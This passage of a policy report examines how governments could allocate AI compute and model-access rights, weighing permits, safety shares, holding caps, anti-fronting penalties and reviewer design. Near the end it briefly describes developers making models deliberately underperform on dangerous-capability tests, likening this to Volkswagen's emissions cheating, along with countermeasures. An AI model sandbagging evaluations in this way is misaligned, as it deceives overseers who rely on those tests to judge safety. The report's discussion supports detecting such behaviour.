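A new lab could buy permits like anyone else, and it would need none for runs below the threshold. The multiplier would probably be a problem, because the lab would have no record of safe releases to show the evaluators and would pay for a full evaluation on its first run, while a large lab could spread the same work over several runs. Christoph compares the idea to rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier loans. This comparison should worry newcomers, because since the 2000s large banks have been able to use their own models to work out many of their risk weights, and the results have usually been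 lower than the standard weights that small banks must use.

A multiplier also changes how much computing the cap allows. If every developer reached a multiplier of 0.8, the same permits would cover 25% more computing. Christoph would probably accept that, since the computing would be safer, but it makes the evaluators' judgement as important as the cap. He also acknowledges other weaknesses, including that developers could split up a run to stay below the threshold.

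### Google's internal market for chips

All three permit proposals assume that companies would trade rights to compute. Google already runs such a market among its own teams to allocate several hundred thousand chips for training AI models (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026, *Quota Marketplace*).

Google's managers give each business unit a "market weight", which fixes its total buying power. Managers inside the unit give each team a regular income of credits. When a team has jobs waiting, software bids for chips on its behalf, and roughly every minute the system finds the price at which demand equals supply. A team that bids 1,000 credits when chips cost 10 credits gets 100 chips, or 60 if it needs only 60. The system charges the team for the chips it occupies.

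A unit can't gain buying power by issuing more credits. If its weight is 600 and it issues 300 credits an hour, each credit is worth 2 standard units. If it issues 600, each is worth 1.

Sivan and colleagues compare a market pool with a conventional pool of similar size and the same chip type, in which administrators assign chips to teams for months at a time. Jobs occupied 93% of the chips in the market pool, compared with 75% in the conventional one. Low-priority jobs that ran only when chips were free took up 5.67% in the market pool and 33.5% in the conventional pool. Google didn't assign teams to the pools at random, so differences between the teams may explain part of the gap. Still, the comparison is good evidence that frequent repricing can bring idle chips into use.

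The market contains a small version of grandfathering, because some units own chips they bought before it existed. If a unit owns 30 chips and buys 70 more at 10 credits each, it counts its own chips as free and charges its teams the average, 7 credits per chip. Its teams can then run jobs worth 8 credits per chip, while a unit with no chips of its own has to turn down jobs worth 9.

However, Google's teams all work for the same company, so a team that gives up chips is still helping its own employer. If OpenAI sold compute rights to Anthropic, it would be helping a competitor, and it might prefer to leave the rights unused. Google's teams also bid with credits instead of money, so they never have to borrow to bid and can't go bankrupt.

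Entry also works differently at Google, where a manager awards a new team its income of credits on merit, before any trading, by deciding that its work matters. If the team needs more, the manager can create more credits. A government with a fixed cap can't do that, and it has no comparable way to judge the worth of a new company's work. The marketplace therefore shows that trading can allocate compute quickly once someone has decided who gets the buying power, and an AI permit scheme would have to make that decision first.

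### Minimum shares for customers and safety

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) proposes that the government tell frontier companies how to divide their own compute, with no permits to buy or sell. At least 70% would serve outside customers and at least 25% would go to safety research that the company publishes, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The safety share would start at about 5% while auditors learned what worked.

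Auditors with wide access inside the companies would check the figures. Safety research and capability research are hard to tell apart, so the main rule would require companies to publish the results of their safety research and, with some exceptions, the code. A company that labelled capability research as safety research would fund all of it but share the benefit with its competitors. Companies would also have to agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from outside, because either could turn serving customers back into research.

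Customers would gain most. If a lab now uses 45% of its compute to serve them, raising that share to 70% would increase the supply by more than half. Prices would tend to fall, unlike under a cap on computing time. Start-ups that build products on other firms' models would benefit. Non-profit safety groups would too, because companies could meet the safety minimum by donating compute to them.

AI Futures Project doesn't say how the rule would treat a new lab. With these shares, a company may use at most one chip for capability research for every 14 that serve customers, so a new lab with no customers couldn't do any capability research. If it wanted 10,000 chips for research, it would need 200,000 altogether, and customers for 140,000 of them. At $30,000 a chip, it would have to spend $6 billion instead of $300 million.

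The outcome would reverse if the rule covered only companies already at the frontier. A follower with 50,000 chips could then put as much compute into research as a leader with a million. It could catch up quickly, but the rule would apply to it once it reached the frontier. The government would have to decide exactly when a company had done so, and each follower would have a reason to argue that it hadn't.

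Fixed shares leave officials little room for favouritism. AI Futures Project would eventually prefer a cap on each company's estimated risk, but it warns that a government could use risk estimates to punish a company it disliked, while a compute share applies to every frontier company equally. Merit awards have the same weakness as risk estimates, because a rejected applicant can rarely prove bias.

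### Who should give up the compute

Reserving compute for safety leaves less for other uses. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a single lab that starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. The regulator in the model wants to lower the chance of a catastrophe without harming customers too much or delaying progress too long. The model covers the "takeoff period", the 18 months in which AI goes from automating all coding to outperforming top experts.

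If customers give up the compute, they get less service meanwhile, but new models arrive on time. If capability research gives it up, safety researchers have longer to prepare for each new model, but customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that research will release when it ends. Gan finds that the better choice depends on how much of that released compute customers could use. If customers would end up with more than 63.5% of the lab's compute after the takeoff period, the compute should come from them alone. Below that, capability research should contribute too.

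In the model, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% when the compute for extra safety work comes from customers and the lab does most of that work early. The 75% comes from a worked example by AI Futures Project and isn't an estimate, so the direction of the result is more useful than its size. Gan also notes that, in one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. With so much compute in research, taking some away causes little delay, and capability research becomes the better source even if customers could use all the compute this frees. This supports taking compute mainly from research, as AI Futures Project would. The model has only one lab, so it can't show effects on entry.

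Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between AI labs and finds that adding competitors makes each lab race harder, because each gains from arriving first but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. The version with three labs starts from the same assumed 75% chance of catastrophe. Requiring all three to spend 25% of their compute on safety lowers that chance to 53.6%. A common limit on capability research instead lowers it to 4.1%, but stretches the takeoff period from 18 months to 69.

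If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would slow to the pace they would have agreed on. That favours Plan A's combination of open research and tradable permits over a scheme that only limits compute. But in practice labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

Gan's racing result applies to labs that compete to build the most capable model, so it gives a government no safety reason to keep out firms that run existing models or build products on them.

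## Which rules limit hoarding, front companies and lasting privilege?

Whatever method a government uses to award scarce rights, some holders will leave them idle, pass them to ineligible outsiders or try to keep them permanently. Regulators of radio spectrum, airports and public contracts have written rules against all three practices. Most of these rules help somewhat, but each has drawbacks.

### Caps on what one company may hold

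A holding cap limits the share of the rights that one company may have, including those held by firms it controls. In the earlier example, suppliers may sell 60 million hours of computing a year, at a price of $3.60 an hour and a cost of $2. A company that withholds a million hours gives up $1.6 million in profit, but the price of all its other hours rises by four cents. It gains if it holds more than about 40 million hours, two-thirds of the total.

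A cap of two-thirds would stop this kind of hoarding. Regulators usually set lower caps because a few large holders could collude or refuse to serve start-ups that compete with them.

From 1994 the FCC let a company hold at most 45 of the 180 megahertz then available for mobile phones in most areas, which left room for at least four operators. The average price of a minute fell from about 47 cents in 1994 to 11 cents in 2002. New digital networks and new licences explain much of that fall, so the fall is only weak evidence that the cap lowered prices. Operators complained that the cap kept them from building better networks, and the FCC dropped it in 2003. Mergers then cut the number of national operators from six to four within three years.

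The cap also has to be a share of everyone's combined computing capacity, because limits set as a share of a company's own computing, like those in the AI Diffusion Rule, favour the biggest companies.

### Use it or lose it

An airport slot is permission to take off or land at a set time. According to Fortune's *Coronavirus is forcing airlines to fly more 'ghost flights'* (2020), an airline that uses a slot at least 80% of the time in one season automatically keeps it for the next, and otherwise loses it. The rule stops airlines from hoarding slots, but it also gives them a reason to fly nearly empty planes.

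In one recent winter the German airline Lufthansa ran 18,000 unnecessary flights to keep its slots, according to National Geographic's *The scandal of 'ghost flights'* (2022). The airline said the flights were poorly booked because of the pandemic, not empty. Fortune (2022) reports that about 2,000 nearly empty international flights left British airports in the last three months of 2021. Regulators had by then lowered the share of slots that airlines had to use to keep them to 50%, but the monthly number of such flights did not change, so airlines may have had reasons other than keeping slots to fly them.

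The Government Accountability Office's *Slot-Controlled Airports* (2012) examined the same rule at four American airports. It found that the Federal Aviation Administration relied on airlines' own reports and let them meet the 80% requirement across a pool of slots. An airline with 100 slots in a pool could leave 20 permanently idle, while an airline with two could not leave either idle. Airlines were also 75% more likely to schedule planes with fewer than 100 seats at these airports than at others of similar size, so they were using slots without using much of the airports' passenger capacity.

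Better records from new software showed that Newark had unused capacity, and the FAA removed the airport's schedule limits in 2016, which let several airlines add flights. But in March 2026 the Department of Transportation still had no progress to report on applying the 80% test to each slot.

Idle chips would be even easier to disguise. If a company had to keep 80% of its 10,000 H100s busy but had work for only half, it could run pointless programs on another 3,000. At 700 watts a chip and eight cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $1.5 million a year, while a competitor would pay about $74 million a year to rent those chips at $2.80 an hour. A better rule would require licence holders to offer idle time to others at the market price, although an auditor would still have to judge which programs were pointless.

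### Expiry, re-auction and repayment

When a right expires, the government can offer it to someone else. The old holder usually wins again, because it already owns the equipment and knows the customers. The economist Mark Zupan counted 3,516 renewal decisions for American cable-television franchises, and the existing operator lost only seven.

Licence expiry might work better for chips than for cables, since a company has to replace its chips every few years anyway. A five-year licence would roughly match the life of the hardware. But the building that houses the chips lasts much longer, and a holder that expects to lose its licence will stop investing in the building.

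Governments also need legal power to take rights back. The FAA let airlines buy, sell and lease slots from 1986 but stated that the slots were not their property. According to an FAA notice, some carriers complained that existing airlines had kept 95% of the slots, leaving little capacity for others. When the FAA later wanted to auction slots, GAO concluded that the agency lacked the authority and could not keep the proceeds (the trade group NATA's *GAO Says FAA Lacks Authority to Auction Slots*). An AI law that creates valuable rights should therefore state from the start when they end and how the government will resell them.

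Resale with repayment lets a favoured firm sell its right to anyone, as long as it repays its discount. Suppose a small firm pays $45 million for a right worth $60 million to it, and a large company would pay $80 million. If the small firm sells and repays the $15 million discount, it makes $20 million, compared with $15 million if it keeps the right. The sale still takes place, but openly, and the public recovers the discount.

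The FCC requires a small firm that sells to an ineligible buyer within two years to repay its whole discount. The repayment falls to 75%, 50% and 25% of the discount for sales in the third, fourth and fifth years. Firms can avoid repayment by waiting five years to sell, as Dish planned to with SNR and Northstar. The FCC tried a ten-year schedule, but a court struck it down in 2010 because the agency had not given the public proper notice.

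### Who controls the holder

The FCC's six questions came after SNR and Northstar had signed their contracts. The US Small Business Administration tells firms in advance what an acceptable partnership looks like. A large company can become an approved mentor to a small firm and bid with it for reserved contracts. According to the rules on eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, the small firm must:

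- own at least 51% of any separate joint company
- run the contract day to day, under a named manager whom the mentor does not employ
- do at least 40% of the partners' work, including more than administrative tasks

The 40% applies only to the work the partners do themselves. On a $10 million services contract, they may pass half of the money to outside firms, so the small firm might do only $2 million of the work.

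A strict control test can also keep out a real competitor. In 2008 Canada reserved part of a spectrum auction for new operators, and Globalive, which launched Wind Mobile, was one of the winners. The law required Canadians to control telephone companies, but the telecoms regulator found that the Egyptian company Orascom, which supplied about two-thirds of the equity and most of the debt, in fact controlled Globalive. The cabinet overruled the regulator in December 2009, and Wind started selling within days. Ten years later, Canada's Competition Bureau found that the big operators charged 35% to 40% less where smaller challengers had more than 5.5% of the market.

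Orascom, which backed Wind, had no Canadian network to protect. Customers would have gained little if one of the three big operators had backed Wind instead. A regulator who wants competition should therefore ask who controls a company and also whether its outside backer already competes in the market. The second question would not help where the aim is security, because a restricted company is ineligible even if it is new to the market.

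### Limits on subcontracted work

US regulations also limit how much of a reserved contract a small firm can pay to outsiders. Under section 125.6, the limit is 50% of the government's payments for most services and supplies, 75% for special trades such as plumbing, and 85% for general construction. The limits differ because some industries normally subcontract more than others. A general builder, for example, hires many specialists.

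The rule has several exceptions. Work subcontracted to another firm in the same programme doesn't count against the limit, so a small cleaning company could pass $8 million of a $10 million contract to another eligible company. Workers leased from a staffing company usually count as the firm's own. This would be a large gap in an AI scheme, because a start-up could lease engineers from a big lab and get almost all its skilled work from outside without breaching the limit.

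A Small Business Administration rule (2019) also lets firms leave out some cloud computing costs. This makes sense for a start-up that rents servers to analyse hospital records. But the exclusion applies only if computing isn't the main purpose of the contract, so it would probably not cover a contract for computing itself.

The limit does little if nobody checks it. A 2014 GAO review found that contracting officers often weren't monitoring compliance. Officers can ask for invoices and subcontracts at any time, but this takes work for both them and the firms. Officials normally measure compliance over the contract's first term and then over each extension. An AI programme could lower the limit with each extension as a young firm learned.

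### How large the penalty has to be

Fronting pays if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. Suppose again that a right is worth $60 million to the eligible firm and $100 million to the outsider, so fronting gains them $40 million together. If regulators catch one front in five, the loss from being caught must be more than

40 ÷ 0.2 = $200 million

This total includes the loss of the right itself. If the regulator cancels the right before it has earned anything, the pair lose $100 million, and the fine must also exceed $100 million. With a fine of exactly $100 million, fronting would bring in 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = $60 million on average, the same as obeying the rule.

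| Chance of being caught | Total loss needed | Fine needed if the right ends at once | Fine needed if half its value is already earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $400 million | $300 million | $350 million |
| 20% | $200 million | $100 million | $150 million |
| 40% | $100 million | None | $50 million |
| 50% | $80 million | None | $30 million |

Under the small-business rules, the fine is the larger of $500,000 and the amount spent on subcontractors above the limit. A firm that subcontracted 90% of a $100 million services contract would exceed the 50% limit by $40 million and owe a $40 million fine. With a one-in-five chance of being caught, it would expect to pay $8 million. That may be enough to deter cheating on an ordinary contract with thin profits, but it would not deter a pair of firms with $40 million to gain. Prison terms and bans from future contracts add to the deterrent.

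A start-up can't pay a $200 million penalty, so the outsider has to be liable too, or the firm has to post a bond. The penalty would also cost honest licence holders $4 million each on average if regulators wrongly punished one in 50 of them.

Catching more fronts is usually cheaper than raising fines. The False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the US government, allows a whistleblower to receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Even 15% of a $200 million recovery would be $30 million, enough to tempt an employee who knew about a front to report it.

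Customers could also help identify front companies. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes a national register of frontier models, with penalties for commercial buyers who fail to check that a model is on it. If companies that rent computing had a similar duty, many people might expose each front.

### Published criteria, deadlines and reasons

Rules on licence holders don't prevent favouritism by the officials who choose them. Published criteria let a refused applicant show that it qualified. The evidence on official discretion is mixed and comes mostly from public contracts in Italy. Decio Coviello, Andrea Guglielmo and Giancarlo Spagnolo found that when officials had more discretion, the same firms won more often, but the work was no worse. Audinga Baltrunaite and colleagues found that with more discretion, politically connected firms won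 more contracts and the winners were less productive.

Published criteria can also become outdated. Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power that runs it, so a test based on training compute may soon miss dangerous systems. The Institute for Law & AI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* uses "governance misspecification" for rules based on a stand-in measure that later stops working. Scheduled reviews reduce the problem, but each change of criteria gives applicants another chance to lobby.

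Default approval means that an application succeeds if officials miss a deadline. In America, for example, a company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after applying, unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) orders a halt. Chip export licences have a deadline but no default approval.

Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines were more likely to have later safety problems than drugs approved at other times. They found this even though the FDA did not automatically approve drugs when it missed a deadline, but FDA officials disputed the data. Automatic approval would suit a small chip order or the renewal of a licence with no violations, where delay does more harm than an occasional mistake. It would be a poor rule for the first release of a model that might help people build weapons.

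There is better evidence for giving applicants reasons and a right of appeal. Companies that lose bids for US federal contracts can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), and in about half of recent cases they get some relief, often because the agency corrects its own mistake. GAO has 100 days to decide, and the contract is usually on hold until it does. Because the AI market moves fast, an established company could use protests just to delay a newcomer, so an appeal should not hold up other applicants.

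American law gives chip buyers much less protection, because it exempts most export-control decisions from the usual court review. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) warn that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. They advise regulators to define what a lab is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. If it began only once a lab had a licence, the rules would favour incumbents, because a company losing its licence would have stronger legal protection than one seeking its first.

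### Several reviewers

Hadfield proposes that the government set the results it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and license several private reviewers to work out how companies should meet them. Each company would choose its reviewer. Competition between reviewers would make the threat of losing a licence believable, because the government could hardly shut down a sole reviewer without stopping every company's approvals.

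A company that chooses its reviewer may choose the most lenient. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that credit ratings became less informative as the agency Fitch gained market share from Moody's and Standard & Poor's. Hadfield answers that a reviewer that misses the government's targets would lose all its business. But this doesn't solve the problem when disasters are rare, because a lenient reviewer could look fine for years.

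An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested another solution. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit. For some factories, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

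AI Futures Project would average the estimates of several risk assessors, giving each the same weight for every company. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.5%, 1% and 3%, and the limit is 1%. The company would pass if it could choose the first assessor but fail on the average of 1.5%. Averaging removes the benefit of shopping around for a lenient assessor, but it costs three assessments instead of one, and the added expense would burden newcomers most.

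### Reserves for newcomers and sunset clauses

Reserves can bring in new firms, but those firms often don't last. In 2012 the Dutch government reserved spectrum for a newcomer. Tele2 bought it, built a network and merged with T-Mobile's Dutch business in 2019. In Canada, Telus bought one 2008 entrant, Public Mobile, in 2013, and Rogers bought another, Mobilicity, in 2015. A third, Wind, survived under new owners. Customers in both countries had more choice for several years, which may justify a reserve even if the newcomer eventually sells.

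A reserve can also go unused. At Reagan National Airport in Washington, regulations set aside 12 slots an hour for private and unscheduled flights, and GAO found that these flights used about one an hour in the summer of 2011. Security restrictions after the September 2001 attacks had driven most of them away, but the reserve stayed. Reserved computing time left unclaimed for a month should therefore go back to the general pool.

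Officials could also add capacity for newcomers rather than take it from incumbents. GAO once recommended withdrawing some airport slots from the airlines that held them and redistributing them by lottery. The Department of Transportation instead relaxed its rules and, from October 1997, granted 93 extra slots for flights between smaller markets and airports in Chicago and New York. Adding slots was easier politically, and the same approach would work for model access, but a government that has capped computing can add capacity only by raising the cap.

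A sunset clause ends a licensing scheme unless lawmakers renew it. Many American states adopted such clauses for occupational licences, but the economists Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons found only eight cases in 40 years of a state ceasing to license an occupation. Licence holders turn up to defend the scheme, while the people it kept out are hard to organise. A sunset clause may still force officials to publish data, but it also makes investors uncertain about what rights will be worth after the scheme expires.

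### Safe holders and tradable rights

Licences for AI compute or model access differ from most airport slots and spectrum licences in two ways. A government may grant one because it trusts the holder's safeguards, so it can't let the holder sell it to just anyone. And if the government publishes its safety test, a developer can prepare a model to pass it without making the model safer.

Volkswagen programmed diesel engines to recognise the official emissions test and run cleanly only during it, and researchers caught it by measuring cars on the road. AI Futures Project expects that some developers could similarly make their models deliberately underperform when tested for risky abilities. It suggests training the model further on the tested tasks to bring out hidden ability, and having AI auditors search the developer's work for signs of this. Keeping the test questions private also helps.

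The usual way to deal with resale is to let any firm that meets an open safety standard qualify, then let qualified firms trade quantities among themselves. Alaska's halibut fishery has worked roughly like this since 1995. To buy most types of catch quota, a person needs 150 days of commercial fishing experience and usually has to be on board, and no one may hold more than a small percentage of the total. The season grew from a few days to about eight months. Despite the cap, the number of quota holders fell by more than 40% over the following decades.

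The design gives outsiders much less reason to use front companies. In the $40 million example, if qualifying costs $20 million, the outsider would do better to qualify and buy the right openly. Regulators could then focus on outsiders that can't qualify, such as companies under export restrictions.

But trading can also send computing to the least careful qualified firm. If two firms could each earn $100 million from the same chips, but one spends $30 million on safety and the other only the $10 million the standard requires, the careful firm can bid up to $70 million and the other up to $90 million. The government therefore has to make the standard as strict as it wants firms to be, because they won't gain in the market by exceeding it. Christoph's risk multiplier would reward extra care, but only by giving the evaluators more discretion.

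The experience a fisher needs also doesn't depend on how much quota they buy, whereas a lab that can safely run 10,000 chips may not be ready for a million. The government would need to set several levels of qualification, each with a maximum quantity, and check a buyer's level before a large trade. With only five to ten frontier companies, there might be few sellers, and a lab might refuse to sell to its closest rival. Regular auctions of part of the supply would help.

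Early access to a model doesn't run out, so it doesn't need the trading step. The government could admit every organisation that meets the standard and ban transfers. For computing, letting organisations qualify and then trade seems better than a fixed list of approved firms if the standard is strict and reviewers are quick, though no government has tried this for AI.

| Harm | Rule that limits it | Side effect | Strength of the evidence |
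|---|---|---|---|
| One company holds rights to raise prices or block rivals | Holding cap | May keep capacity from the best user | Moderate in theory; weak from spectrum |
| Rights sit idle | Use it or lose it | Wasteful use, such as nearly empty flights | Good on the side effect; moderate on the benefit |
| A holder keeps its right for good | Expiry and re-auction | Less investment near the end | Weak: cable operators almost always kept their franchises |
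| A favoured firm sells its discount for profit | Resale with repayment | Firms wait until repayment ends | Moderate, from spectrum |
| An outsider uses a front company | Control test and large penalties | Can shut out real newcomers with outside money | Strong that fronts occur; weak on how many the rules deter |
| Outsiders do all the work | Subcontracting limit | Excludes firms still learning | Weak, because officials often don't check |
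| Officials favour some applicants | Published criteria, reasons and appeal | Gaming, outdated tests and delay | Mixed on discretion; good that appeals correct errors |
| Applications wait too long | Deadline with default approval | Unsafe approvals | Moderate, and disputed for drugs |
| Reviewers go easy on their clients | Random assignment or averaging | Higher review costs | Strong from one experiment on pollution |
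| New firms can't enter | Reserve for newcomers | Idle capacity or later sale to an incumbent | Moderate, from mobile phones |
| A scheme outlives its purpose | Sunset clause | Uncertainty for investors | Weak: states have rarely ended occupational licences |
| Safety approval blocks useful trade | Qualify, then trade | Rights may go to the least careful qualified firm | Untested in AI; moderate from fishing |
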